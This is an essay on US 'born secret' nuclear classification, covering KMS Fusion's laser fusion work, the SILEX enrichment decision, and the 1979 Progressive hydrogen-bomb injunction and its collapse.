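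The researchers themselves told the government about their work. According to Hewlett, KMS consulted the Commission late in 1969, and the Commission regarded the results as born classified because they might be useful in designing hydrogen bombs. Brueckner remembered going to the Commission's director of classification, who advised him to protect his position by applying for patents. He also remembered Commission officials visiting him in 1969 and telling him that his work was classified and he had to stop. He and Siegel appealed to the Commission's leadership, and its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, eventually let them continue. Brueckner thought the Commission had been strict but fair and had delayed him by only a few months. Wellerstein, who has studied the letters from the time, writes that they give a different impression.

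Part 26 would have provided a procedure for this case. Without it, the Commission went back to the no-cost contract, which it had used in the 1950s. Under such a contract, the company agrees to follow the Commission's security rules and receives no payment.

Two years earlier, the Commission's General Counsel had advised against using contracts to control private data. He thought it would be "very unorthodox" to require private individuals to sign them, because governments normally issue rules that apply to everyone. Separately negotiated terms might also treat people unequally and so lead to constitutional objections. But when a single company wanted permission to continue, a contract meant that the Commission no longer had to prove that the Act covered private data, because the company had consented.

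KMS continued, and in 1971 it formed a subsidiary, KMS Fusion, which had about 40 scientists. Wellerstein found signs in Brueckner's papers that all of them had to be American citizens who had never worked on military laser projects, though Brueckner did not remember such conditions. On May 1, 1974, the company produced the first neutrons from laser fusion in the United States, which was evidence that some of the fuel had fused. According to GAO, Congress's audit agency, private investors had paid for everything up to then. KMS soon asked the Commission for money, and in February 1975 it received its first federal contract, worth $350,000.

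The secrecy rules made it harder for KMS to claim credit for its ideas. In September 1972 scientists at Livermore published an article on laser fusion in *Nature*. Brueckner was upset because it contained things that classification had kept him from saying in his own earlier papers. The Commission decided what KMS could publish and also funded the work of the company's main rivals. Livermore's scientists could more easily get their results declassified, which Brueckner disliked but accepted as unavoidable.

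Brueckner also had to wait for credit through patents. He applied for one on fuel pellets in July 1970 and received it in October 1981. The government can hold up a patent with a secrecy order, but he did not say whether it had done so here. Wellerstein believes that at most half a dozen of KMS's patents ever came out. KMS owned the rights, and Brueckner never made any money from the patents.

The original plan failed because the early calculations had greatly underestimated how much energy the lasers would need, not because of secrecy. Brueckner left in 1974, when it was clear that something important was missing from the theory.

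### SILEX and the department's regulation

Silex Systems, an Australian company, began developing a laser method of enriching uranium, known as SILEX, in 1992. USEC, an American company, bought the rights to evaluate and develop the process in 1996. The Department of Energy's *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* (2001) announced that the Secretary of Energy had classified some of the companies' information as privately generated Restricted Data. The notice appeared in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, on June 26, 2001.

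The notice is very short and does not identify the classified elements or explain how the department learned about them, though officials almost certainly knew about the purchase by an American enrichment company. The newsletter Secrecy News (2001) reported that the department was concerned that SILEX could be used to make material for weapons as well as for power plants. An official described the procedure as "non-adversarial" and said the owners would not contest the decision.

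Development continued under classification. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later licensed a General Electric and Hitachi plant in North Carolina that was to use the process. Arms control groups, including the Federation of American Scientists, had argued that the technology carried unusual proliferation risks.

The department published the notice because of a regulation it had adopted in 1998, 10 CFR part 1045. Public interest groups had criticized the whole idea of privately generated Restricted Data, and the department kept the idea but made it harder to use. Under the regulation, only the Secretary or the Deputy Secretary could make each decision, they could not delegate it, and the department had to announce it in the *Federal Register*. The regulation also barred officials from classifying any information if there was significant doubt about the need to do so.

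The regulation treats the Secretary of Energy's decision as the act that classifies the information, as in ordinary classification. Quist points out that this does not fit the Atomic Energy Act, which gives officials no power to put information into the Restricted Data category. In his view, the SILEX data had been restricted since the Australians first worked them out, and the Secretary merely confirmed this in 2001.

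This difference matters most to a company before any decision has been made. Under the regulation, the department will not treat private work as classified until one of its two most senior officials decides that it is. But a regulation cannot amend the Act, so a company that has heard nothing cannot be certain that its work is unrestricted. Another laser company could learn from the notice that parts of SILEX were secret, but not whether its own research overlapped with them.

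The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), a final rule published on December 21, has since revised part 1045 to reflect changes in law and policy. The 1998 wording governed the SILEX decision, but a company with a new process has to consult the revised text.

Formal decisions of this kind are rare. In 2007 FAS's *A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process* called SILEX "the rarest of birds" in American classification policy. Secrecy News once described it as the only case, but published a correction after Andrew Weston-Dawkes, director of the department's Office of Classification, recalled at least one other, which also involved laser enrichment. The government has controlled private research more often than the number of formal decisions suggests, because it controlled the centrifuge companies and KMS through permits and a contract, without any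 published decision.

### Why the companies complied

As of 1980, Cheh knew of no case in which the government had asked a court to stop a company's atomic research or had prosecuted a company for sharing its own data. The government imposed security rules instead, a practice she thought "perhaps more invidious" than its treatment of the press. The rules applied regardless of the company's intentions, whereas the offenses in section 2274 depend on the speaker's state of mind. A company that shared its results only with trusted employees and domestic customers would have had little to fear from that section. Such a company might well have won in court if it had refused a permit or a contract.

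None of the companies tried, probably because they needed the government's cooperation. An enrichment company needs a license to build a plant and handle nuclear material, and a dispute over secrecy could hurt its application. The government was also a likely source of income, and KMS turned to it when investors became hard to find. In 1969 the Commission was considering how to transfer its own enrichment plants to private industry, so any company that hoped to take part had good reason to stay on friendly terms with it.

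Secrecy also does less harm to a company than to a publisher. Companies keep their methods from competitors anyway, and in 1964 the Atomic Industrial Forum complained mainly that the Commission might not be secretive enough. A magazine makes its money by publishing. It needs no license to write about physics, does not depend on the government as a customer, and does not have to tell officials what it is working on, as an applicant for a permit or an atomic energy patent does. Cheh observed that the government can stop only those articles it happens to hear about beforehand.

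This contrast has exceptions. *Scientific American* complied in 1950, although the article's author, Hans Bethe, was a consultant to the Commission and so had government ties that most writers lack. Complying also sometimes meant a large loss for companies, as when the four centrifuge companies gave up their research altogether.

Their compliance is weak evidence that the born secret reading is correct. The Justice Department had doubted it, and the Commission could avoid a ruling by using permits and contracts. These methods also worked only on companies that wanted something from the American government. The Commission could ask four American companies to abandon the centrifuge, but it had no such leverage over the European companies whose research had made the centrifuge attractive.

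## The 1979 injunction against The Progressive

In March 1979 the Department of Energy asked *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, with a circulation of about 40,000, not to publish an article on the hydrogen bomb. *Scientific American* had complied with a similar request in 1950, but *The Progressive* refused. To stop publication, the government had to persuade a judge that the Atomic Energy Act covered an article by a private citizen and that the Constitution allowed a court to ban it.

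### How Morland worked

Howard Morland, the author, was a freelance writer and Air Force veteran who had taken only a few science courses in college. He wanted the United States to give up its nuclear weapons. In a talk at a law school symposium, Morland (2005) gave several reasons for telling "the H-bomb secret". He thought opening a model warhead at his lectures would show people that the bomb was an industrial product, made of parts from particular factories. He and the editors expected that publication would do no harm and that the First Amendment would protect them from severe punishment. He also wanted a test case to challenge the Act's constitutionality.

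In January 1978 Howard Morland asked a physics seminar in Alabama whether anyone knew the secret of the hydrogen bomb, and a student offered an answer. Morland compared the answer with drawings in two encyclopedias. He interviewed five prominent scientists, but each either didn't know the secret or wouldn't help. That spring *The Progressive* hired him to write about nuclear secrecy and gave him $500 for travel. He took the unclassified tours of six of the seven factories that made components for hydrogen bombs, and said he learned everything about the factories except what they made.

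Morland also drew his guesses and showed them to people who might be able to correct them. George Rathjens, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had for years challenged his graduate students to work out the secret, but none had succeeded. He told Morland he doubted that the design in one of the drawings would work. At Los Alamos in November, a veteran of the Manhattan Project looked at an encyclopedia drawing and made a remark that gave Morland the idea he was missing. By December, Morland had a drawing he thought fit to publish.

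Morland had no clearance and worked from unclassified sources, but he relied on the kind of expert hints that the Livermore experiment had tried to exclude. His article is therefore weaker evidence than the Livermore design of what someone can derive from a library alone. The article was also partly wrong, and Morland concluded after the case that several of the ideas the government had tried to suppress were mistaken.

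### The draft reaches the Department of Energy

Sam Day, the magazine's managing editor, sent the draft out for technical review in February 1979. Four of the readers were physicists at Argonne National Laboratory, which works for the government but does not design weapons. DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues recall in *Born Secret* (1981), their book about the case, that they found serious technical errors in the draft, no dimensions or other numbers, and some plausible ideas that were new to them. They thought any competent physicist who worked on the problem would probably arrive at the same ideas. They also felt that Morland could attack government secrecy with far less detail, and recommended extensive revision.

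One of the four, George Stanford, also worried that publication might take some of the mystique out of the hydrogen bomb and so prompt research that nobody would otherwise have begun. Day replied that mystique did not deter any government with the industry and the desire to build the bomb, and that it mainly kept the American public ignorant.

Another copy reached Rathjens through a graduate student. He telephoned the magazine to urge the editors not to print the article. When they refused, he gave the draft to the Department of Energy and told the editors he had done so. According to DeVolpi and colleagues, the department did not respond at once. With a deadline approaching, the editors sent the department their final version themselves and asked officials to check its accuracy. Their book dates this delivery to early March, but Robert Warren, the federal judge who later heard the case,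 dated it to February 27 in his published opinion, *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979).

The editors may also have wanted a confrontation. When Morland learned that his drawings had gone to Washington, Day and the editor, Erwin Knoll, promised him they would fight any censorship up to the Supreme Court and defy the Court if they lost. *The H-Bomb Case*, a retrospective account, reports that Knoll exclaimed "I love it!" on his way to meet the government's delegation.

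The department's general counsel, Lynn Coleman, telephoned the magazine on March 1 and told Day and Knoll that the article contained Restricted Data and that publishing it would injure the United States and help other nations. The next day Duane Sewell, an assistant secretary of energy, assured them in person that the department did not want to stop the whole article, and he offered to help them rewrite the restricted passages. The article ran to 3,350 words, according to Time's *A judge uses "prior restraint"*, and a physicist on the magazine's side counted only eleven manuscript lines in the first two passages that the government wanted removed. But the editors' subject was secrecy, and letting officials help edit the article would have conceded the point they wanted to contest.

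On March 7 the magazine's lawyer said it would publish unless the government promptly obtained a court order. The government sued the next day. The only federal judge in Madison withdrew, and Warren, who sat in Milwaukee, took the case. On March 9 he issued a temporary restraining order, which bars an act until the court can hold a fuller hearing. The magazine's lawyers obtained security clearances, but Morland and the editors chose not to, because clearances would have limited what they could publish, so their own lawyers could not tell them everything about the case.

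### The rule against prior restraint

Until 1695, printers in England needed approval from church or state authorities before publishing anything, according to the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Freedom of Expression in the United States*. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone defined liberty of the press as freedom from such control before publication, but he thought the government could still punish a publisher afterwards.

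American law now limits punishment for speech too, but it remains more hostile to prior restraint. Oakes (1982), in *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint Since the Pentagon Papers*, quotes the usual reason: a prior restraint suppresses speech before anyone has adequately determined whether the Constitution protects it. He also quotes the law professor Alexander Bickel: "A criminal statute chills, prior restraint freezes." In *New York Times v United States* (1971), Justice Byron White wrote that he would have no difficulty upholding convictions on facts that would not justify a prior restraint.

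Warren had two main precedents. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down an order that had stopped the publication of a newspaper judged "malicious, scandalous, and defamatory". Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes allowed a few exceptions. In wartime, for instance, the government could stop anyone from publishing the sailing dates of troop transports or the location of troops.

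The other precedent was *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Pentagon Papers case. The Nixon administration had tried to stop two newspapers from publishing a leaked classified history of the Vietnam War, and lost six to three. The majority did not agree on a single test. The best-known test comes from Justice Potter Stewart, who would have allowed a restraint only if disclosure "will surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people.

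### Whether the secret was already public

Both sides presented their evidence in sworn written statements. The defense argued that the article contained only what any diligent person could find, and that other countries already had the information or could get it. The government conceded that some of the information was public, but argued that the article also contained core information that nobody had published, and that the danger came from explaining certain concepts together for the first time. Earlier disclosures therefore did not settle the case, and a court had to compare their practical effect with that of the new article.

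The government's most impressive witness was Hans Bethe, whose own article the Commission had cut in 1950. Bethe swore that despite some technical errors, sizable portions of Morland's text correctly described the essential design of hydrogen bombs. He did not believe that the concepts appeared in the public literature or that scientists outside the weapons programs knew them. Roger Batzel, the director of the Livermore laboratory, was certain that he would have noticed if anyone had published the data. The Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy warned of proliferation. One government witness admitted that he was not a scientist and could not judge the article himself.

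For the defense, Theodore Postol of Argonne swore that any competent physicist could reach Morland's conclusions from a diagram in the *Encyclopedia Americana*, which accompanied an article by Edward Teller, one of the bomb's inventors. Postol also drew on a published article by Bethe. His three Argonne colleagues thought an independent panel might well conclude that many scientists, in America and abroad, could work out as much as Morland did from public documents. Another defense physicist called the secret "a major discovery in 1950, but not in 1979", according to excerpts the magazine printed in *The United States vs. The Progressive* (1979).

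Each group of experts had a weakness. Most of the defense physicists knew nothing about real hydrogen bombs, so they could say that Morland's ideas were easy to reach but not whether they were correct. The government's witnesses did know, but such knowledge can make it hard to judge what an outsider could deduce, as one defense affidavit pointed out. Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist with long experience of thermonuclear weapons, supported the defense and had neither problem, but the government had most of his second affidavit placed in the court's secret file. Five other physicists filed statements for the magazine although none of them was legally free to read the article. The Justice Department had not cleared three of them before the hearing, and the other two refused on principle to apply for clearance.

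The failure of Rathjens's students is some evidence for the government, though they were studying political science, not physics. A better test would have resembled the one at Livermore, using competent physicists who had no clearances, had not read the article, and worked only from open literature. The American Civil Liberties Union wanted a panel of independent experts to advise the court. Warren declined because he thought a panel would only add to the opinions he already had.

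### Warren's reasoning

Warren heard argument on March 26. To get a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the court reaches a final decision, the government had to show that it was reasonably likely to win the case and that it would suffer irreparable harm without the injunction. Warren also had to weigh the public interest and the harm the order would do to each side.

The judge first decided that the article contained concepts he could not find in public sources, and that these were vital to the operation of the bomb. Even where the facts were public, he thought, Morland had needed skill to separate the relevant from the irrelevant and to make the right guesses. He cited the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine in which others would not have seen that information.

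This is the compilation argument, and it is partly right, because a good synthesis saves its readers work. But Taylor's calculation also supports the defense, because he needed no secret documents to make it and a foreign government can employ physicists too. The argument also has no obvious limit. James Goodale, a lawyer and New York Times Company executive, criticized it in *‘Born Classified’* (1979), a newspaper column from the week before the ruling. He objected that every invention combines facts in the public domain, and thought that if writing such an article was as easy as it seemed, plenty of people around the world could do it.

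Warren did not think the article was a "do-it yourself" guide to the hydrogen bomb, and he accepted that building one requires a large, sophisticated industry and a group of imaginative scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized nation avoid blind alleys and move faster. He recalled that in the late 1930s French physicists left an important step out of an equation for the chain reaction, and for about a year none of their colleagues noticed. A basic idea can therefore be hard to find but easy to use once someone has pointed it out. Warren also addressed the objection that other countries would get the bomb eventually. He answered that time can matter a great deal, and gave the example of Hitler's V-1 and V-2 weapons, which came too late to change the outcome of the war.

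Warren never estimated how much time the article would save. One government witness noted that the countries with hydrogen bombs had taken between two and nine years to develop them after building a fission bomb, but that time included all the engineering and testing, which the article would not have helped with. Warren also observed that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American test, which he took as a sign that the information was hard to obtain. This is weak evidence, because most countries lacked the industry, the material or the wish to build one. DeVolpi and colleagues add that fission bombs are destructive enough for most small countries.

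He next distinguished this case from that of the Pentagon Papers in three ways. Those documents were historical, between three and twenty years old. In 1971 the government had given no cogent reason why publishing them would affect national security, except that it might cause embarrassment. In 1979, unlike in 1971, the government could rely on a specific statute.

The point about age has some merit. The concept of the hydrogen bomb was older than most of the events in the Pentagon Papers, but American weapons still used it. Warren's account of the government's 1971 case is less fair. Oakes, one of the appeals judges who heard it, recalled that officials predicted irreparable damage to diplomatic relations and the exposure of military decision-making. Oakes had doubts about one cable and some material on Thailand. The government did give reasons, but most of the justices found them insufficient.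 Warren was more willing to accept officials' predictions.

Warren's best ground for distinguishing the Pentagon Papers case was the statute. The Atomic Energy Act provides for injunctions, whereas the Espionage Act, on which the government relied in 1971, does not. The *Times* had also told the Supreme Court that the standard it proposed, which required disaster to be nearly certain, was for cases without a statute. Goodale replied that the Atomic Energy Act makes it an offense to "communicate" Restricted Data, and that judges in the Pentagon Papers case had held that the same word in the Espionage Act did not cover publishing. His argument is not conclusive, because the Atomic Energy Act also forbids anyone to "disclose" the data, and printing a secret in a magazine would normally count as disclosing it. Warren simply stated that the statute's terms include publication.

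However, the statute could not settle the case by itself, because Congress cannot authorize what the Constitution forbids. In his formal findings of March 28, Warren wrote that the danger would have justified an injunction even without a statute.

### Reason to believe

The government also had to meet the "reason to believe" requirement of section 2274(b). Knoll swore that he was "totally convinced" publication would benefit the country. Morland swore that ordinary citizens needed the information to form opinions about nuclear weapons. Their sincerity may not have mattered, because a person can have good reason to believe something without believing it.

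Warren found that the defendants had reason to believe publication would do harm. He reasoned that not all the data were publicly available, at least not in the same form. He did not discuss which nation would use the article or what the defendants knew about it, so he inferred their state of mind from the article's content.

If an accurate and unpublished account of a weapon always gives its author reason to expect harm, the requirement adds little, and the offense becomes the mere disclosure of Restricted Data. Congress made that a crime only for the people in positions of trust whom section 2277 covers. Goodale thought the government could have stopped the publication of John Phillips's Princeton bomb design on the same theory, because the necessary showing might not be difficult under the Act's general language.

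Warren could have relied on evidence more specific to these defendants, because Coleman and Sewell had warned the editors before the lawsuit that publication would help other countries. But if such a warning is enough, the department can supply the missing element of the offense just by telephoning a publisher.

### The disparity of risk

Warren then compared the two mistakes he might make. If he wrongly ruled against the magazine, he would seriously infringe First Amendment rights. If he wrongly ruled against the government, he could "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", after which nobody would have a right to publish anything. A country can regain lost freedoms by overthrowing a dictator or repealing a bad law, but it cannot bring back the dead. He called this difference the "disparity of risk".

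The argument has the form of an expected-loss calculation. A judge who wants to minimize expected losses should issue the injunction if *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the probability that publication causes a catastrophe that would not otherwise happen, *H* is the harm of that catastrophe, and *C* is the harm of suppressing the article. Warren regarded *C* as serious but limited and *H* as practically unlimited. On those terms, any *p* above zero justifies the injunction, and Warren did not estimate *p*.

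For the article to lead to annihilation, another government would have to use it, get a hydrogen bomb sooner because of it, and start or provoke a war with that bomb, and the war would have to spread until it destroyed the United States. If, for illustration, the chance at each of these four steps were one in ten, the combined chance would be one in ten thousand. Someone could reasonably think even that too high for a few paragraphs in a magazine, but the same reasoning would justify suppressing many publications about physics, chemistry or disease.

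The Supreme Court's tests exclude such reasoning by requiring that the harm be nearly certain and imminent. Justice William Brennan later emphasized the word "surely" in Stewart's test. Judge Warren left it out when he wrote that the government had shown "grave, direct, immediate and irreparable harm". He found that the article "could" shorten other countries' programs, and he referred to a "likelihood" of injury. In one finding he wrote that publication "will" cause direct and immediate damage, but the damage he described was faster weapons development abroad. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, had sworn only that publication would substantially increase the risk of proliferation.

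Warren also compared the article to the troop movements in *Near*, reasoning that machines and bombs had largely replaced foot soldiers and that a nuclear war could begin without warning. The comparison is strained because the United States was at peace and because a country that learned something from Morland would still have years of work ahead, whereas an enemy who learns when a ship sails can sink it that week.

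A small risk of catastrophe can also be a reason to publish. Knoll and Day believed that secrecy sustained the arms race by keeping citizens out of the debate. DeVolpi and colleagues argue that the government's secret decision to develop the hydrogen bomb lost a chance for an international agreement against it. If they are right, suppression might slightly raise the probability of nuclear war. Warren answered that the public could debate nuclear policy without the technical details. This is one of the stronger parts of Warren's opinion, because the Argonne reviewers had thought much the same about Morland's draft. But the argument depends on how much the deleted passages mattered, not on the size of the catastrophe.

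Judge Warren knew the problem would not be limited to hydrogen bombs. A brief from the Federation of American Scientists impressed him. In it, the Federation suggested that a technology such as recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, might one day reveal means of destruction that nobody should publish. The Federation thought the parties should settle such conflicts outside court, so Warren gave them until two o'clock that afternoon to accept a panel of five mediators: two weapons scientists, two media representatives, and a lawyer or retired judge as chair. *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*, a newspaper report from the time, describes this as a last-minute plea for voluntary censorship. The plea failed, and Warren issued the injunction.

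### The best defense of the ruling and its critics

A defender of Warren can rely on the procedure rather than the talk of annihilation. Warren had to decide quickly on a highly technical subject, with a famous physicist and three cabinet secretaries warning of serious harm. He could lift an injunction later if they turned out to be wrong, but he could not recall a published magazine. The order covered only the technical passages, and Congress had expressly provided for injunctions. Even Bickel, arguing for the *Times* in the Pentagon Papers case, had told the Supreme Court that he would draw the line at the hydrogen bomb.

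These considerations suggest limits that the disparity of risk does not. A judge could require a specific statute, an exceptionally destructive weapon, concepts not yet public, and deletions that leave the political argument intact. Warren found all of these, so his ruling need not extend to every dangerous subject. But the same considerations justify a short delay better than a long one, because a temporary order gives a court time to find out whether the information is really secret. Warren did not use that time to have independent experts examine the question or to have the witnesses questioned in court.

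On March 11, the *Times* thought a week or two of restraint was tolerable. By March 25 it thought the government had failed to prove its case, and after the ruling it wrote that Judge Warren had yielded to the authority of distinguished witnesses whose judgments he felt too ignorant to dispute. This is a little harsh, because Warren read the affidavits on both sides and acknowledged that intelligent and patriotic people disagreed completely. But given that disagreement, it is hard to see how the government had shown that harm would surely follow.

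Legal scholars also concentrated on the standard of proof. Bennett (1980), in *The Broadening Of The Pentagon Papers Standard*, called the result an "impermissible misapplication" of the national security exception. Oakes included the case in a lecture warning that several recent decisions foreshadowed a "dangerous expansion" of the exceptions to the rule against prior restraint. Mary Cheh doubted that Congress had meant the statute to cover private authors at all. Warren hardly dealt with that question. He quoted the definition of Restricted Data and applied it to Morland without examining the legislative history.

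The criticism of the standard is persuasive. Warren had grounds for a short restraint while he investigated, but he said the government had met Stewart's test, and his findings do not show that it had. It is fair to ask whether that test should govern publication of a hydrogen bomb design, and Warren could have argued openly for a weaker one. Goodale thought the magazine should consider not pressing for a final decision, because the facts were unsympathetic and the courts were becoming less protective of the press. Warren thought many in the press feared that an appeal would permanently damage the First Amendment.

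### What the ruling binds

The preliminary injunction bound only the magazine, its two editors, Morland and anyone acting with them. It was meant to last until the court reached a final decision, which it never did. A federal district judge's opinion does not bind other judges, even in the same district. The appeals court never ruled on Warren's reasoning, because the government dropped the case in September 1979 after a newspaper published another amateur's account of the bomb.

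The district court's opinion is a precedent only in the sense that lawyers can cite it and judges can find it persuasive. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* states that the opinion "continues to provide precedent" for future decisions on classification, while DeVolpi and colleagues concluded that the legal precedent had yet to be established.

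The Department of Energy has not treated the ruling as a general license to censor. When the physicist Kenneth Ford wrote a history of the hydrogen bomb, the department's reviewers asked him for extensive changes. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *H-Bomb History Published Over Government Objections* (2015), they did not try to interfere with the book's publication or compel him to make the changes.

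## How the hydrogen bomb article came to be published

The injunction of March 26, 1979 bound only *The Progressive*, its editors and Morland, so anyone else could still write about the hydrogen bomb. On March 10, Secretary of Energy James Schlesinger had already telephoned editors at four major newspapers, partly to keep the article from appearing elsewhere. According to DeVolpi and colleagues, one editor asked whether he was concerned about the precedent or the article itself, and Schlesinger replied that he was concerned about both and that either would be sufficient.

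At first the press offered little opposition. The *Washington Post* advised the magazine the next day not to publish. But over the following six months the government lost control of the information, largely through its own mistakes.

### The letter to Senator Glenn

On April 25 the four Argonne physicists who had reviewed Morland's draft wrote to Senator John Glenn, who chaired a subcommittee on nuclear proliferation. They were troubled that government officials had stated in public court affidavits that Morland's description of the bomb was essentially correct, if incomplete. The physicists pointed out that nobody could have deduced this from public information. They regarded the affidavits as a breach of security and raised the possibility that it was deliberate.

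The First Amendment Encyclopedia describes the letter differently, as a list of published sources that revealed the secret. The physicists' account is more reliable because they wrote the letter and reprinted it in their book.

Glenn's subcommittee took several weeks to send the letter to the Department of Energy for comment, and the department classified it in response. By then the physicists had also sent copies to major newspapers as background, not for publication. On June 11 the *Daily Californian*, a student newspaper at Berkeley, printed excerpts. The department obtained a court order against further publication, and two days later the students printed the whole letter. Seven newspapers eventually published it, according to the encyclopedia.

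### The reports on the library shelves

Meanwhile Dmitri Rotow, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union, had visited the public section of the government's library at Los Alamos. On the shelves he found a 1956 progress report on the development of hydrogen weapons. The library had also made a similar 1958 report available to the public.

Officials had declassified both by mistake. GAO's *Erroneous Declassification of Nuclear Weapons Information* (1979) traced such errors to a program that declassified nearly 1.5 million documents between 1971 and 1976. Reviewers took shortcuts to speed up the work, and some lacked expertise in classification or did not understand the reports. One very sensitive document was available from July 1975 until May 1979, and nobody kept a record of who had read or copied it.

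GAO's *DOE's Erroneous Declassification of Nuclear Weapons Design Documents* (1979) reports that about 6 percent of the documents in one group that officials rechecked should have stayed classified. At that rate, the whole program would have released some 90,000 documents in error, though the officials may have started with a group they already had doubts about.

### An opinion the defendants could not read

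The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, arguing that the secret was already public. He heard the argument in closed court on June 12. The day before, the two sides had agreed that the 1958 report revealed all three concepts the government called the essential secret of the hydrogen bomb.

On June 15 Warren refused. He held that declassifying the reports by mistake did not put them in the public domain, and that the government could still protect information that had already been released if its further release would endanger national security. The library had removed the reports as soon as officials discovered the error. Whether foreign scientists or agents had seen them before then could "only be a matter of conjecture".

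Warren took the meaning of "public domain" from a 1975 decision about a book on the Central Intelligence Agency. That decision held that a leak does not make a secret public, because readers distrust rumors but tend to believe an official who is in a position to know. This is a good reason to discount a reporter's guess, but a poor reason to discount a weapons report that the government had written and put in a public library, since readers would have had every reason to trust it. Warren also treated the uncertainty about foreign readers as a reason to leave the injunction in place, although the government had to justify a prior restraint.

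He was more convincing about the newspaper and magazine articles that had appeared since March, which he found speculative and vague. He distinguished between specifying the concepts that matter and mentioning many that may or may not matter. He also revealed that in March he had thought two of the three concepts might already be public, so the injunction had depended only on the third.

Because the opinion discussed these concepts, the government classified it. Morland and the editors were not allowed to read it, so they could not study the reasons they had lost or discuss them with their own lawyers. The opinion now appears in the published law reports.

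The magazine then asked the appeals court and the Supreme Court for a faster hearing, and both refused. Morland and the editors learned only from the court that the magazine's lawyers had earlier waived the right to one. When three appeals judges heard the case in Chicago in mid-September, the government was making a much broader argument, that the First Amendment does not protect technical information.

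### Charles Hansen's letter

Charles Hansen, a 32-year-old computer programmer in Mountain View, California, collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby. He had run a contest for the best hydrogen bomb design based on public sources. He submitted the entries to the Department of Energy for clearance, and the first design the department classified would win.

Hugh DeWitt, a Livermore physicist, sent Hansen a copy of the Argonne letter without knowing that the Department of Energy had classified it. On August 27 Hansen wrote an 18-page letter to Senator Charles Percy. He set out how much an amateur could deduce, including a bomb design that was not as good as Morland's, which Hansen had not seen. He also accused several prominent scientists, including Edward Teller and George Rathjens, of giving away secrets, in some cases wrongly, and asked why the government had not prosecuted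 them.

Hansen gave copies of the letter to several newspapers. The department classified the letter and obtained a temporary order against the *Daily Californian*. The *Chicago Tribune*, which was not known for liberal views, told the government it would print parts of the letter and challenged officials to intervene. Before it could do so, the *Madison Press Connection* in Wisconsin published the letter on September 16.

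The government then dropped its cases against *The Progressive* and the *Daily Californian* as moot, meaning a ruling would no longer have any practical effect. The appeals court vacated the injunction, and the magazine printed Morland's article in its November issue. A month later Morland published corrections, based partly on the Los Alamos report and Hansen's letter.

The government said it dropped the case because Hansen's letter had let the secret out. This is hard to reconcile with its position in June, when it insisted that a vague or partial account elsewhere was no reason to release Morland's more accurate one. DeVolpi and colleagues think officials were relieved to end the case without damaging the born secret reading of the Act. The timing fits their view, because the appeals judges had heard the case only days earlier, and a defeat would have bound federal trial judges in three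 states. But the official reason also makes some sense, because several newspapers were ready to print Hansen's letter and an order against one magazine could no longer achieve much. Only the government's internal papers could show which reason mattered more.

### How an objection can disclose a secret

Hansen's contest worked because an official objection reveals information. People without clearances can make many guesses about a bomb but cannot test them. If the department asks a publisher to remove some passages and leave others, the publisher learns which ones the department considers important.

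The size of the effect depends on how selective the officials are. Suppose, for illustration, that an outsider's guess has a 20 percent chance of being right, and that officials object to 90 percent of correct guesses and 10 percent of wrong ones. By Bayes's rule, the chance that the guess is right after an objection is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69.

If officials don't object, the chance that the guess is correct falls to about 3 percent, so their silence is informative too. They reveal nothing only if they are equally likely to object to wrong and correct guesses.

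In practice, classification was an unreliable sign that a design was correct. The department classified Hansen's letter despite its weaker design, and Morland later decided that some of what officials had tried to suppress in his article was mistaken. The definition of Restricted Data also does not require the data to be correct. Classifying a design therefore shows only that it concerns a nuclear weapon, and perhaps that it is accurate enough to worry officials.

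A lawsuit removes much of this ambiguity. To get an injunction, the government has to show that publication would do serious harm, and a badly wrong design would do very little. The government therefore has to present evidence that the author is right. Hans Bethe swore that sizable portions of Morland's text should be classified because they describe the essential design and operation of hydrogen bombs. Another affidavit, which the magazine printed in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, described the draft as more "comprehensive, accurate, and detailed" than anything in the public literature. Before the lawsuit, a foreign weapons designer would have had little reason to trust a freelance writer who had taken a few college science courses.

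The government filed some of this evidence in secret and could have filed all of it that way. That would have disclosed less, but it would also have left the defendants and the public even less able to challenge the case. Secret filings did not prevent every slip. DeVolpi and colleagues report that officials ignored a warning from Theodore Postol, one of the Argonne physicists, that the references in his own unclassified affidavit might lead readers to classified ideas in college textbooks.

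The usual alternative is "no comment", where officials neither confirm nor deny what an outsider has written, whether it is accurate or absurd. This protects the secret only if they do it consistently. If they denied false claims and declined to discuss true ones, people would soon be able to tell which were true. The policy also prevents officials from asking an author to delete anything, so when they see a dangerous and largely correct draft, they must either let it appear unconfirmed or intervene and risk confirming it. The Livermore experiment had to guard against the same kind of leak through an expert's reactions, and developers who want to hide what an AI safeguard looks for face a similar difficulty.

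The department would probably have protected the information better by staying silent about Morland's article. *The Progressive* was a small magazine, and without the case few weapons designers abroad would have heard of the article or had grounds to believe it. The department could not have known in March that the restraint on publication would fail, but it could have foreseen that its own affidavits would lend the article credibility.

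### Bethe's article in 1950

The Atomic Energy Commission had faced a similar choice over the article Bethe wrote for *Scientific American*, and in that case it prevailed. President Truman had approved work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, and Bethe's article, in the April issue, asked him to reconsider. The historian Alfred McCoy recounts in *Scientific American* that the Commission saw a draft because Bethe had circulated it among colleagues. When the Commission's telegram forbidding publication arrived, the printer had already printed part of the issue.

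Gerard Piel, the publisher, asked what the Commission objected to. It replied that any details could compromise national security, which amounted to "no comment". But it could not keep to this position and also let the article appear. After a closed meeting, it agreed to publication with what Piel called "ritual deletions", so the editors learned which passages mattered. Time reported that the Commission wanted four technical paragraphs removed.

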